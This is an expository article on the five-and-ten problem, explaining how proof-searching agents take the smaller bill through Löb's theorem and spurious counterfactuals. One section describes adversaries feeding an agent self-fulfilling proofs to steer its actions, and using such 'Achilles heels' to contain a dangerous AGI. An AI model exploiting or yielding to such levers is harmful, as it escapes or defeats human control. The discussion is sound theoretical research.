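# The five-and-ten problem: spurious counterfactuals in agents that reason by logical implication

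## The choice between $5 and $10, and an agent that decides by proof

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. A computer program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it values only the money, so it should take the $10. But if the program can read its own source code and judges each action by proving what follows from it, some natural ways of writing it lead it to take the $5. This happens even though the program has correct information about the bills and every step of its proof is valid.

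The difficulty starts when an agent asks what would happen if it took a given action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that theories of rational choice face when the agent is part of its own world, begins with a case where this question causes no difficulty. Someone playing a video game is outside the game, which works as a function from button presses to pictures. The function has an output for every press, including those the player never makes, so choosing well means looking for the input with the best output. An agent inside its world has no such function to query, because there is only one world and the agent's action is a fact about it.

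Their version of the puzzle puts this into code. A() is the agent's program. U() is a program that represents the whole world and returns the agent's utility, a number for how good the outcome is.

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5
```

U() takes no input. It runs A() and returns the same number every time, because both programs are deterministic. Suppose that A() returns 10. Anyone who reads the code can easily tell that U() would have returned 5 if A() had returned 5. But this supposes that a fixed computation has a different result from its actual one, which is rather like supposing that 7 is even. An agent that knew enough about its own code could work out which of its two options is impossible, and it would then need some rule for reasoning from an impossible premise.

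Ordinary probability does not easily solve the problem. The usual method scores an action by the conditional probability of each outcome given that action, P(outcome and action) / P(action). Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent is certain it will not take the $5, this ratio is 0/0 for taking the $5, which is undefined.

### An argument for the smaller bill

The puzzle also has an informal version without code. The entry *5-and-10* on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this theory first appeared, gives roughly this reasoning: I have to pick one of two bills. Suppose I pick the $5. I maximise money, so if I pick the $5, it must be the larger sum. Therefore I should pick the $5.

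A person can reasonably treat "I maximise money" as a generalisation about themselves, which taking the $5 would refute. But what a program's code does is a mathematical fact, so a program that has its own code and considers taking the $5 has no obvious reason to give up that fact before any other part of mathematics.

The argument goes back at least to August 2009, when Gary Drescher, who wrote the book *Good and Real*, made it in a comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). That post was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Drescher's agent chooses among numbered actions, each worth its own number. The agent first considers action 7 and correctly values it at 7. It then supposes that it chooses action 6. Since it maximises utility and already knows of an option worth 7, it reasons that action 6 must be worth at least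 7, which contradicts the action's actual value of 6. Drescher argued that a supposition contrary to fact always forces the reasoner to drop some other fact. The agent reaches the wrong value if it drops the fact that action 6 is worth 6, but keeps the correct one if it drops the fact that it maximises utility. On this view, competing decision theories are different policies about what to drop.

Yudkowsky answered within days, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), that his theory never draws the bad inference. It evaluates an action by cutting the decision's output off from whatever produced it and tracing only what depends on that output. Supposing in this way that somebody chose action 6 over action 7 therefore gives no evidence about how good action 6 is, although learning that they chose it would. Drescher agreed, and said the example was meant only to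 show that one must specify what to hold fixed.

That exchange doesn't mention $5 or $10 bills. The name appears in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short technical note by Fallenstein from a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Fallenstein refers to "what is called" the 5-and-10 problem, so the name was already in use. The note links to a comment in the 2009 thread, and Drescher's is the only comment there that fits. It is unclear who changed the 6 and 7 to 5 and 10. By the time of the note, the problem had already moved from informal self-knowledge to formal proof, which makes it possible to state exactly what goes wrong. Fallenstein credits Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, with a concrete example, posted in March 2012, of an agent that uses a sound proof system (one that proves only truths) and still takes the $5.

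### Implication, proof and programs

In classical logic, "if P then Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case. Logicians call this *material implication*. For example, "if Paris is in Spain, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true because Paris is not in Spain. An implication that is true only because its antecedent (the "if" part) is false is *vacuously true*. If the agent takes the $5, then "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10, then U() = 1,000,000" are both vacuously true.

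A counterfactual states what would happen if something were done, whether or not anyone does it. It takes more to make a counterfactual true than a material implication. For a glass I never dropped, "if I had dropped this glass, it would have broken" is true and "if I had dropped this glass, it would have floated" is false, even though both material implications are true. A counterfactual is called a counterpossible when its antecedent is logically impossible, such as a deterministic program returning something other than its actual output. Demski and Garrabrant note that the need for counterpossibles rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals. A *spurious counterfactual* is a claim about an untaken action that the agent's method accepts even though it does not reflect what the action would bring about.

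The agent uses material implication because there is a complete theory of how to prove such statements, and a machine can check the proofs. The usual setting is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and induction. PA can express claims about programs and proofs because these are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode. "A() returns 10" thus abbreviates a long sentence of arithmetic. If a program halts with some output, PA proves that it does, since a step-by-step record of the run can be turned into a proof. So, as Fallenstein observes, PA proves which action the agent takes and disproves that it takes any other. The agent's code can refer to itself through quining, which means that it contains instructions for rebuilding its own source. Programs that print their own text use the same trick.

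For any sentence P, □P is the arithmetical sentence "PA proves P". So □(2 + 2 = 4) is true and □(2 + 2 = 5) is presumably false. A theory is *sound* if it proves only true statements; adding the axiom 0 = 1 to PA would give an unsound one. Some later versions of the agent also use a halting oracle, an idealised device that determines whether a given program ever stops. No real computer can do this for all programs. To find out whether PA proves a sentence, the agent can write a program that runs through all proofs and stops at the first proof of that sentence, then use the oracle to check whether the program stops.

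One theorem about □ does most of the damage in the five-and-ten problem. Martin Löb proved it in 1955. If PA proves that the provability of P would make P true, then PA proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true") only if it can prove P. When P is 0 = 1, □P → P says that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

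The theorem has odder effects on programs that act on proofs. Suppose a program goes through all the proofs of PA in order and returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof of "this program returns 1". Let P be the sentence that it returns 1. If P has a proof, the program will find it and return 1, so P is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The program therefore finds a proof and returns 1 instead of running forever, even though P is true only because the program acts on a proof of P.

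### Updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should think of its decision as the result of a computation that may be running in several places, and should choose as though it were setting that result in all of them. Proof-based agents came out of an attempt to make this idea precise. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* illustrates it with two calculators from the same factory, one sent to Mars and one to Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. You know everything about how they were built, but you have not done the multiplication. When you see 56,088 on the Mars calculator, you know what the one on Venus shows. Neither display affects the other, but both depend on the result of the same computation.

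*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) introduced what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent is an algorithm S that receives an input and must return an output. If S returns Y, it follows immediately that every program that calls S on that input gets Y. Returning Y also has consequences for programs that never call S, if they call another routine that always gives the same output as S. The physical universe counts as one more program that contains S. The agent considers each possible output, works out how the programs it cares about would then run, and returns the output whose results it likes best. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does this without first discarding the possibilities that its observations seem to exclude. Wei Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" tells the agent what follows logically from returning Y, and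 listed the subroutine's workings as an open problem.

### Slepnev's agent

In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev put a proof search into the gap. The set-up of Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, has two programs. agent() returns a number that stands for an action. world() calls agent() somewhere in its code and returns a utility. These are A() and U() under longer names. agent() can read the source of both, so it is uncertain of nothing except what it has not yet deduced. It works like this:

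```
def agent():
    for every proof up to a fixed maximum length:
        if it proves "agent() == a implies world() == u":
            record the pair (a, u)
    return the a recorded with the largest u
```

"Implies" is material implication. If the search finds nothing of the right form, Slepnev suggested, the agent might return an arbitrary action.

He tried the agent on Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for theories of this kind. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already made its move when you choose. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act physically brings about, recommends both boxes: their contents are settled, and two boxes hold $1,000 more than one. Those who follow the advice tend to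 leave with $1,000, while people who take one box leave with a million. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, counted the one-box answer among the main points in his own theory's favour. As a program, with 1 for taking the single box and 2 for taking both, the problem looks like this:

```
def world():
    small = 1000
    large = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return large + (small if agent() == 2 else 0)
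```

The first call to agent() serves as the predictor, and the second makes the choice. If agent() == 1, the large box holds 1,000,000, the agent leaves the small box alone, and world() == 1000000. If agent() == 2, the large box is empty and world() == 1000. Each implication can be proved in a few lines without examining how agent() works. The agent records (1, 1000000) and (2, 1000), returns 1, and gets 1,000,000.

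The agent returns 1, so agent() == 2 is false, and every statement of the form "agent() == 2 implies world() == u" is true, including the one where u is ten billion. Slepnev explains why the agent does not prove that statement and take both boxes. The agent returns an action because it has proved an implication with that action as the antecedent, and returning the action makes the antecedent true. If the theory is sound, the implication is also true, so the agent gets the utility it specifies. A proof that taking both boxes yields ten billion would therefore make the agent take both boxes, and world() would have to return ten billion, which it does not. So unless PA proves falsehoods, it has no such proof that the agent could find.

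For the same reason, the agent cannot find a short proof that it will not take some action. From such a proof it could derive, in another line or two, that the action implies any utility at all, and it would then take the action it had just proved it would not take. The wiki entry *5-and-10* contains a variant with this structure, in which the agent reasons that it will never choose the $5, that a false statement implies anything, and that choosing the $5 therefore implies an enormous utility, so it chooses the $5. Slepnev's agent avoids this because, with a sound theory and a search that runs to its end, it never acts on an inflated value, and any error must lie in rating an untaken action too low.

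A reader of Slepnev's post took the argument a step further. Suppose that, besides the two genuine theorems about Newcomb's problem, the search found a spurious one, that taking both boxes yields $5. Together with the genuine theorem for that action, it gives "agent() == 2 implies 1000 = 5". A contradiction implies everything, so the search would also find "agent() == 2 implies world() == 10000000000", and the agent would act on it, with the impossible result just described. So if the search records the genuine theorem for an action, it can't also record one that gives a different payoff for that action, at least if the extra lines fit within the length limit.

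Another reader asked roughly whether the agent could run through this argument itself, conclude that it will take one box, and so cause the trouble the argument rules out. The same reader then found the answer. The argument assumes that PA is consistent, but the agent's proofs are in PA, which cannot prove its own consistency. An outsider who trusts PA can therefore predict the choice with a short argument that is unavailable to the agent. Slepnev took this as an account of what "could" means for a deterministic program. The agent compares options, all but one of which are logically impossible, and never discovers that they are impossible, however well it knows its own code.

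The method also attracted interest because it can work when nobody has marked the places where the world depends on the agent. Commenters pointed out at once that in the Newcomb program one could get the same answer with less computation by replacing each call to agent() with 1, then with 2, and running the result. That shortcut requires the calls to be marked. Vladimir Nesov, whose work Slepnev credited as a source of the idea, described a world in which the text of agent() never occurs. The predictor and the person at the boxes run two other programs, written differently, which happen to return the same value as agent(). A proof search can still succeed, because a proof that the programs agree can serve as a lemma in proving "agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000". The agent finds its copies by deduction, without being told where they are or that it has any. Wei Dai had left this part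 of UDT to intuition. The proof search does it with an algorithm that one could write in any programming language, although Slepnev readily granted that it was hopelessly slow.

He also identified two limits to the method. First, the utility must depend only on what agent() returns. If world() can inspect the agent's source code or time its calculations, it can assign a low utility to any particular design, so no agent does well in every such world. Second, the method doesn't extend to reasoning about other agents. The agent makes the implication for its chosen action true by taking that action, but it has no such control over other agents' actions.

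### The implications nobody vouches for

In an early comment under Slepnev's post, Benja Fallenstein raised what became the central worry. Say the search finds that action 1 implies a utility of 5 and that action 2 implies a utility of 1,000. The agent chooses by comparing these numbers. Slepnev's argument guarantees that it takes action 2 and gets 1,000, but guarantees nothing comparable about the 5. Because the agent never takes action 1, the implication about it is true whatever number it contains, and "the agent would have got 5" has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found that theorem.

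Fallenstein did not think this did any harm in Slepnev's own system, and doubted that anyone could construct a world where the agent would intuitively fail to optimise, short of making the honest proofs too long to find. Fallenstein saw the danger in a similar design, which replaces the proof search with a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements and has the agent maximise expected utility. Such a function can mislead the agent even when it gives little probability to falsehoods, so that measure is not enough to tell good functions from bad. For example, a world could return 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, while the function gives 99% to "action 1 implies a utility of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a utility of 5". The agent compares 1 with 5, takes action 2 and gets 5, as predicted. The statement about action 1 is also true, because the agent did not take that action.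 Both statements the function rated likely are therefore true, yet the agent gets 995 less than it could have. Slepnev replied that such a module can be entirely truthful and "evil" at the same time, and suggested that the difference between the true and the provable protects the original agent.

That protection was weaker than either of them supposed. In the 2013 note, Fallenstein describes the same pattern with proofs instead of probabilities. The agent, choosing between $5 and $10, proves that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 1, so it takes the $5. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 1" then has a false antecedent and is therefore true, so the theory's soundness doesn't rule out a proof of it.

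## How Löb's theorem makes the agent take the $5

Slepnev's agent records every payoff it can prove and compares them when the search ends. Demski and Garrabrant use a simpler agent, which takes the $5 if it can prove a single sentence that gives the $5 a higher value than the $10.

```
def A():
    for every proof up to a fixed maximum length:
        if it proves "(A() == 5 implies U() == x) and
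                      (A() == 10 implies U() == y)"
           for some x, y in {0, 5, 10} with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

As before, U() returns whatever number the agent returns. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the agent's proof search is long enough, it always takes the $5. This is surprising because the agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is worth more, and one would not expect such a proof to exist.

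Three pairs of values have x > y: (5, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 5). A sound theory cannot prove the sentence for (10, 0) or (10, 5), because both sentences are false whatever the agent does. If the agent takes the $5, U() returns 5, which refutes "A() = 5 → U() = 10". If it takes the $10, U() returns 10, which refutes any implication that gives the $10 a value of 0 or 5. That leaves (5, 0). Call its sentence P:

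(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)

P is false if the agent takes the $10 but true if it takes the $5. So soundness alone does not rule out a proof of P, as in Fallenstein's example.

### The derivation

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of P. This follows from the agent's code.
3. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5. This also follows from the agent's code.
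4. When A() returns 5, so does U(). This follows from the universe's code, and it makes "A() = 5 → U() = 5" true.
5. Since A() = 5, the statement A() = 10 is false. So "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is vacuously true.
6. Both parts of P are true, so P is true.
7. PA can carry out steps 1 to 6 itself, because they use only the two programs and elementary logic. So PA proves □P → P.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
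9. The search finds a proof of P, and the agent takes the $5.

The value 0 matters only in step 3, where the agent checks that x is greater than y. Step 5 would work with any other number. Steps 2 and 9 assume that the search is long enough to find a proof of P if one exists. This assumption needs a separate argument.

Step 7 needs justification because PA can prove □P → P only for some sentences P. A commenter on *Pitfalls with Proofs*, an introductory LessWrong post, objected to arguments of this kind on the grounds that a formal system able to prove □P → P for every sentence P is inconsistent. This is correct, but the derivation needs only one instance, which PA can prove because the agent's code responds to any proof of P with an action that makes P true. With different code, PA might be unable to prove it.

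Step 8 can seem circular. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 is worth nothing, and that claim holds only because the agent takes the $5. But the proof of P is an ordinary finite proof, and no line of it assumes P. Löb's method is to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P". Such sentences exist for much the same reason that a program can contain its own source code. The proof then runs as follows:

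```
a.  L ↔ (□L → P)       by the construction of L
b.  □L → □(□L → P)     if L has a proof, so does its equivalent
c.  □L → □□L           if L has a proof, PA can verify that it does
d.  □L → □P            from b and c
e.  □P → P             from the two programs (steps 1 to 7)
f.  □L → P             from d and e
g.  L                  from f, by a
h.  □L                 because lines a to g prove L
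i.  P                  from f and h
```

Only line e depends on the agent. The other lines would be the same for any sentence P for which PA can prove □P → P.

### An agent that does what it can prove it will do

Although P is about payoffs, it is equivalent to A() = 5, given the code of U(). Steps 4 to 6 show that P is true if A() = 5. Conversely, suppose that P is true and the agent takes the $10. Then U() must return 10 according to its code and 0 according to P, which is impossible. Since the agent returns either 5 or 10, it must return 5 if P is true.

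PA can prove this equivalence, so it proves P if and only if it proves A() = 5. Apart from a few extra lines of proof, the agent therefore follows the rule "if I can prove that I will take the $5, take the $5; otherwise take the $10".

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, another LessWrong post, makes this reduction and gives a starker example. Someone has to choose between coffee (utility 1) and death (utility −100). Their rule is to choose death if there is a proof that they will choose death, and coffee otherwise. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, just as it does for the program that returns 1 on finding a proof that it will, so the person dies. The rule is obviously bad, because a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. The five-and-ten agent has the same defect, but it is harder to see there because the sentence the agent proves looks like a comparison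 of payoffs.

Löb's theorem applies directly to a program that looks for a proof that it will take one particular action, and takes that action if it finds one. If the program acts on proofs about either action, it might first find a proof that it takes the $10, so the existence of a proof that it takes the $5 does not immediately imply in PA that it does. *Pitfalls with Proofs* describes a robot that acts on any such proof, and concludes that one could use Löb's theorem to make it take any action. That conclusion is too strong, because PA would be inconsistent if it proved both that the robot takes the $5 and that it takes the $10.

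### True implications and a false counterfactual

Everything that PA proves in the derivation is true. The agent does take the $5, so A() = 5 is true. "A() = 5 → U() = 5" is true because the universe pays 5, and "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true because the agent does not take the $10. □P → P is true because PA proves P and P is true. A commenter under *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* pointed out that one of the two implications in such a sentence must be vacuous, because A() returns only one number.

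The counterfactual "if the agent had taken the $10, it would have got nothing" is false, because U()'s code returns 10 when A() returns 10. PA does not prove this counterfactual, and it has no symbol for expressing one. The mistake is in the agent's decision rule, which takes the 0 from a material implication and compares it with the 5 as if the agent would get 0 by taking the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a *spurious proof* and use "spurious counterfactuals" for the wider problem, which also affects agents that do not use proofs. The wiki entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses the term more narrowly, for low valuations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. The valuation of the $10 fits this description because it stops the agent from taking the $10, which makes the implication true.

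This also makes the mistake hard to correct. The agent never takes the $10, so it never observes how much it would have got by doing so, whereas someone who wrongly believes that a restaurant is bad may eat there one day and find out. Even a complete record of the agent's behaviour would be consistent with P.

### The honest proof and the longer search

A commenter under *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* raised a natural objection: one can prove that taking the $10 gives $10 as easily as one can prove that taking the $5 gives $5. Both follow from the code of U(), so PA has a very short proof of the honest sentence

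(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 10)

The agent's search will find this proof, probably long before it finds a proof of P. But the agent acts only on sentences with x > y, and here x is 5 and y is 10, so it continues searching. It takes the $10 only if the search ends without a proof in favour of the $5, so no proof in favour of the $10 can affect its choice.

PA can prove both sentences even though they give different payoffs for the $10. U() cannot return both 0 and 10, so together the sentences imply only that A() is not 10, which is true.

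With enough room in its search, Slepnev's agent could not have found such a pair of theorems, because it would have derived a payoff of ten billion from them and acted on that. Demski and Garrabrant's agent can also prove that taking the $10 yields ten billion, but it has no instruction to take the $10 on the basis of a proof. It can therefore prove both theorems about the $10 without causing an impossible result.

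More computing time makes the agent do worse. If its search is too short to reach a proof of P, it falls back on its default and gets $10, but if the search is long enough, it finds the proof and gets $5. Extending the search further does not help, because the agent has already returned 5 by then. Demski and Garrabrant describe the error as stable, meaning that the agent cannot get out of it by thinking for longer.

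### Provable, and found by this search

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a 2021 LessWrong post, argues that the derivation confuses two meanings of "the agent proves P". The phrase can mean that P has a proof somewhere in the theory, or that a particular search finds one. Only a proof that the search finds affects what the agent does. According to the post, the inference from "P is provable" to "the agent takes the $5" therefore fails under one meaning and holds only for an uninteresting agent under the other.

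On the reading the post considers more natural, the agent stops at the first proof that either bill is better. Even if P has a proof, the agent might first find a proof of a sentence that favours the $10, and it would then take the $10. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no such proof comes first. The obvious way would be to prove that no provable sentence has a shorter disproof, but this comes too close to proving that PA is consistent.

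Alternatively, the agent could search only for P. The inference then holds, but the post's objection is that this hard-codes the agent to look for one arbitrary statement. Such an agent either returns 5 or runs forever.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent fits neither description. Its search ends early only when it finds a proof of a sentence with x > y, and the agent then returns 5. PA can prove this from the agent's code without assuming its own consistency. An earlier proof that the $10 is better therefore cannot stop the search. The search also has a limit, so the agent always halts, and it returns 10 if the limit is too low.

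The limit answers only part of the objection. P might have a proof too long for the search to reach. □P would then be true, but the agent would not find the proof and would take the $10, so step 2 does not follow from step 1. An agent with a halting oracle avoids this problem because it can check whether a proof of any length exists. For an agent that an ordinary computer could run, the derivation needs a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length.

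### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, proved such a version. Critch (2016) set it out in a preprint, and the journal version appeared as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). It replaces □ with □ₖ, where □ₖQ means that PA has a proof of Q whose length is at most k. The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose that PA proves

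for every k: □ₖp(k) → p(k)

Then there is some number k̂ such that PA also proves

for every k > k̂: p(k)

Critch's theorem is more general. It holds when the length limit is any computable function of k that grows fast enough, such as k itself.

To apply the theorem, let Aₖ be the agent that searches all proofs of length at most k, let Uₖ be the universe that runs it, and let Pₖ be the sentence P with these programs in place of A and U. If Pₖ has a proof of length at most k, Aₖ returns 5, either because it reaches that proof or because it has already found another one with x > y. Pₖ is then true for the reasons in steps 4 to 6. PA can prove this implication for all k at once, as the theorem requires, so PA proves Pₖ for every k above k̂.

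Pₖ is equivalent to Aₖ() = 5, so every agent with a search limit above k̂ takes the $5. Each such agent must also have found a proof of Pₖ within its search limit, because it returns 5 only after finding a proof of a sentence with x > y, and Pₖ is the only such sentence that a sound theory can prove.

The proof fits within the limit because it does not go through the search case by case, even though the search covers all proofs up to that limit. A single proof of fixed length covers every k above k̂, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down. A limit of a billion symbols takes only ten digits to write, so the limit grows much faster than the proof.

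The result was not obvious in advance. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls several people telling him they expected agents with limited searches to behave like the unlimited ones. He had never seen a satisfactory proof and was somewhat suspicious, since a claim can be hard to write up because it is false. Patrick LaVictoire, whose lecture notes *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* include a section on spurious counterfactuals, shared the common expectation. In the discussion of the notes, he wrote that the phenomena stay the same when the search has a limit, as long as the limit is large enough.

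Critch's main example is FairBotₖ, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBotₖ reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof, of length at most k, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet and k is large, both find a proof and cooperate. This is surprising because each program's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. The five-and-ten agent also has a limited search and a default in case it fails, and its search also succeeds when one might expect it to fail. For the FairBots, the self-fulfilling proof leads to a good result.

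After working through the proof, Critch suspected that the effect extends beyond formal logic. He thought it might also appear in other systems that reason about themselves, even neural networks designed for abstract reasoning, but acknowledged that this claim is much harder to make precise.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, doubted whether the result applies to programs that anyone could run. The axioms of PA also hold in *nonstandard models*, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. If k̂ were one of these, no real search limit could exceed it. But the theorem, even as Stevens writes it, first asserts that k̂ exists and only then describes what PA proves about larger numbers. So k̂ is an ordinary finite number whichever model the agent has in mind, though it might be very large.

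The complaint about hard-coding is stronger. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. Suppose the agent instead takes the $10 when it finds a proof that the $10 is worth more, and the $5 by default. The short, non-spurious proof then leads it to take the $10. One reply to the 2021 post defends such contrived agents on the grounds that testing an algorithm for this failure usually requires changing it first, and that a deliberately broken version may still be instructive. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds that one bill is worth more than the other has no default bill, and its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

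## How the order of the proof search decides which proof is believed

An agent with no default bill can still take the $5 if it finds the wrong proof first. Slepnev's March 2012 example is extreme because his agent leaves the whole search to another program.

### A valid proof from a biased source

Slepnev published the example under his LessWrong name, cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides in a way that Slepnev leaves unspecified. To show that action a is best, a proof must end in a sentence of the form "if the agent takes a, the utility is u, and if it does not take a, the utility is at most u".

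In a first attempt, the world program runs the agent on a particular proof P. This cannot work, because P would have to include statements about what the agent does when given P, and so would have to contain its own full text and more. Slepnev instead uses a program Q that outputs the proof. Q can be short even if its output is very long, so the proof can refer to itself as "the output of Q".

```
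def A(proof):
    if proof is valid and its last line is
       "(A(Q()) = a → U() = u) and (A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u)"
       for some action a and utility u:
        return a
    otherwise, decide in some other way

def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10
```

Action 1 plays the part of the $5 bill here, and any other action brings 10. Let X be the sentence that recommends action 1:

(A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5) and (A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5)

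Q goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, which it returns. Quining lets X mention Q while Q's code contains X.

Suppose that PA proves X. Q then finds a proof of X and passes it to A. The proof is valid, so A returns 1, and U() returns 5. The first half of X is therefore true, and the second half is vacuously true because it concerns only the case in which A(Q()) is not 1. So if X is provable, X is true. This argument relies only on the code of the three programs, so it can be formalized in PA. PA therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q's search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

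Nothing in A's code favours action 1. The correct sentence, that action 2 yields 10 and no other action yields more, has a short proof, and A would act on that proof if Q returned it. But Q searches only for X, so it doesn't return that proof. Nesov, commenting on the post, identified two conditions that together make Q dangerous: Q accepts only the spurious argument, and the agent acts on whatever Q returns. An ordinary proof search meets the second condition but not the first, since it accepts any proof of the right form.

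Slepnev concluded that UDT's "mathematical intuition" module must do more than return valid arguments, because valid arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions. He added that someone could build a bad module by accident, for example by having it look first at actions likely to have short proofs.

Q searches through proofs by brute force, which takes exponential time. Slepnev asked whether a faster program could construct the self-referential proof directly, and a commenter sketched one that would assemble it from ready-made parts. Limiting the length of the proofs searched would not by itself protect the agent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the bounded version of Löb's theorem to DupocBot(k), a program much like Critch's FairBotₖ. When DupocBot(k) plays against itself, it cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k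 that it will cooperate. Like X, the statement that it will cooperate is true only if the search for its proof succeeds, and the search does succeed for every k above some threshold. Critch had assumed that the system can verify a proof of length ℓ with a second proof whose length is linear in ℓ, but the 2026 paper requires only a polynomial bound. The same reasoning should apply to a version of Q with a large enough limit.

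### Proofs as an adversary's lever

Nesov joked that this was a new level of danger from an "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, because if you take its answers seriously, "it can argue you into doing anything at all". Casper (2020) develops the idea seriously in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. He defines an "Achilles heel" as a flaw in a system's decision-making that rarely or never shows in ordinary use but causes predictably bad choices in certain unusual situations. One of his examples is an agent that would obey any proof that it will take a given action, and that formally understands this about itself. By Löb's theorem there is then a proof that it takes the action, and the agent will comply whether it found the proof itself or an adversary supplied it. Casper suggests that people might use such a flaw to contain a dangerous system. He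 thinks teaching would be the most promising way to introduce the flaw, but that the flaw might not last.

The contradiction that threatened the claim about the robot in Casper's later *Pitfalls with Proofs* also threatens this agent. According to a footnote in the 2020 paper, an agent that knows its actions exclude one another will act on only the first proof it gets. This avoids the contradiction, but an adversary then has to control which proof comes first.

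Slepnev's construction gives the adversary that control, because Q is the agent's only source of proofs. An adversary who wants action 2 can replace Q, in both A and U, with a program that looks for the sentence recommending action 2. PA then proves that the agent takes action 2 in the new set-up and action 1 in the old one. These statements are about different programs, so they don't conflict.

A commenter on *Pitfalls with Proofs* raised another difficulty. The agent's action may depend on the proof it receives, so the proof has to be about what the agent does when given that very proof, and not every proof format allows this. Slepnev's first attempt failed because of this problem, and Q is his solution.

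### Searching without a bias

A reader called orthonormal asked whether the trick works without a biased Q, when the agent itself goes through all proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that recommends any action. The question was whether someone could write a world program that guarantees that a spurious proof comes first, and Slepnev did not know.

Another reader, gRR, made several attempts, all with world programs that search for proofs. The first ones had a gap in their use of Löb's theorem. To apply the theorem to a sentence S that recommends action 1, PA has to prove that S is true if it is provable. But the agent might find a proof recommending another action before it finds a proof of S. gRR tried to rule this out by arguing that two such proofs would contradict each other. Slepnev pointed out that this argument assumes the proof system is consistent, which the system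 cannot prove about itself.

In a later version, the world program first looked for a proof of S. This made S provable, but gRR noticed that it was provable whatever the agent did. No agent could have got 10 in that world, so that world didn't test the agent's reasoning. gRR then let the world program assume that PA is consistent, but Slepnev gave a counterexample to a step in the new proof. No one in the thread settled orthonormal's question.

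Part of the difficulty is predicting which of many sentences has the shortest proof. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a research associate at MIRI, avoided this by studying agents whose search order is simple and known to them. MIRI announced his paper in October 2014 (*New report*).

### Two steps that depend on the order

The paper by Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, begins with an agent that looks for one payoff per action. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take this action, the utility is u", and once it has proved one such sentence for each action, it takes the action with the highest u. Neither bill is the default. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent might reason as follows, where A is its output and U is its utility:

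1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, from the universe's code.
2. The agent finds this proof and values the $5 at 5.
3. Suppose that PA proves A = 5. Then it also proves A ≠ 10, and therefore A = 10 → U = 0, which is vacuously true.
4. The agent finds this proof and values the $10 at 0.
5. The agent therefore takes the $5. So PA proves □(A = 5) → A = 5.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5. Since PA is sound, the agent takes the $5.

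Steps 2 and 4 infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds and uses it. If this inference were always valid, the same argument would work with the bills exchanged. The agent would find the proof that the $10 yields 10. If PA proved A = 10, the agent would also find a proof that the $5 yields 0, and would take the $10. PA would then prove both A = 5 and A = 10, which is a contradiction, so these steps must fail for at least some agents.

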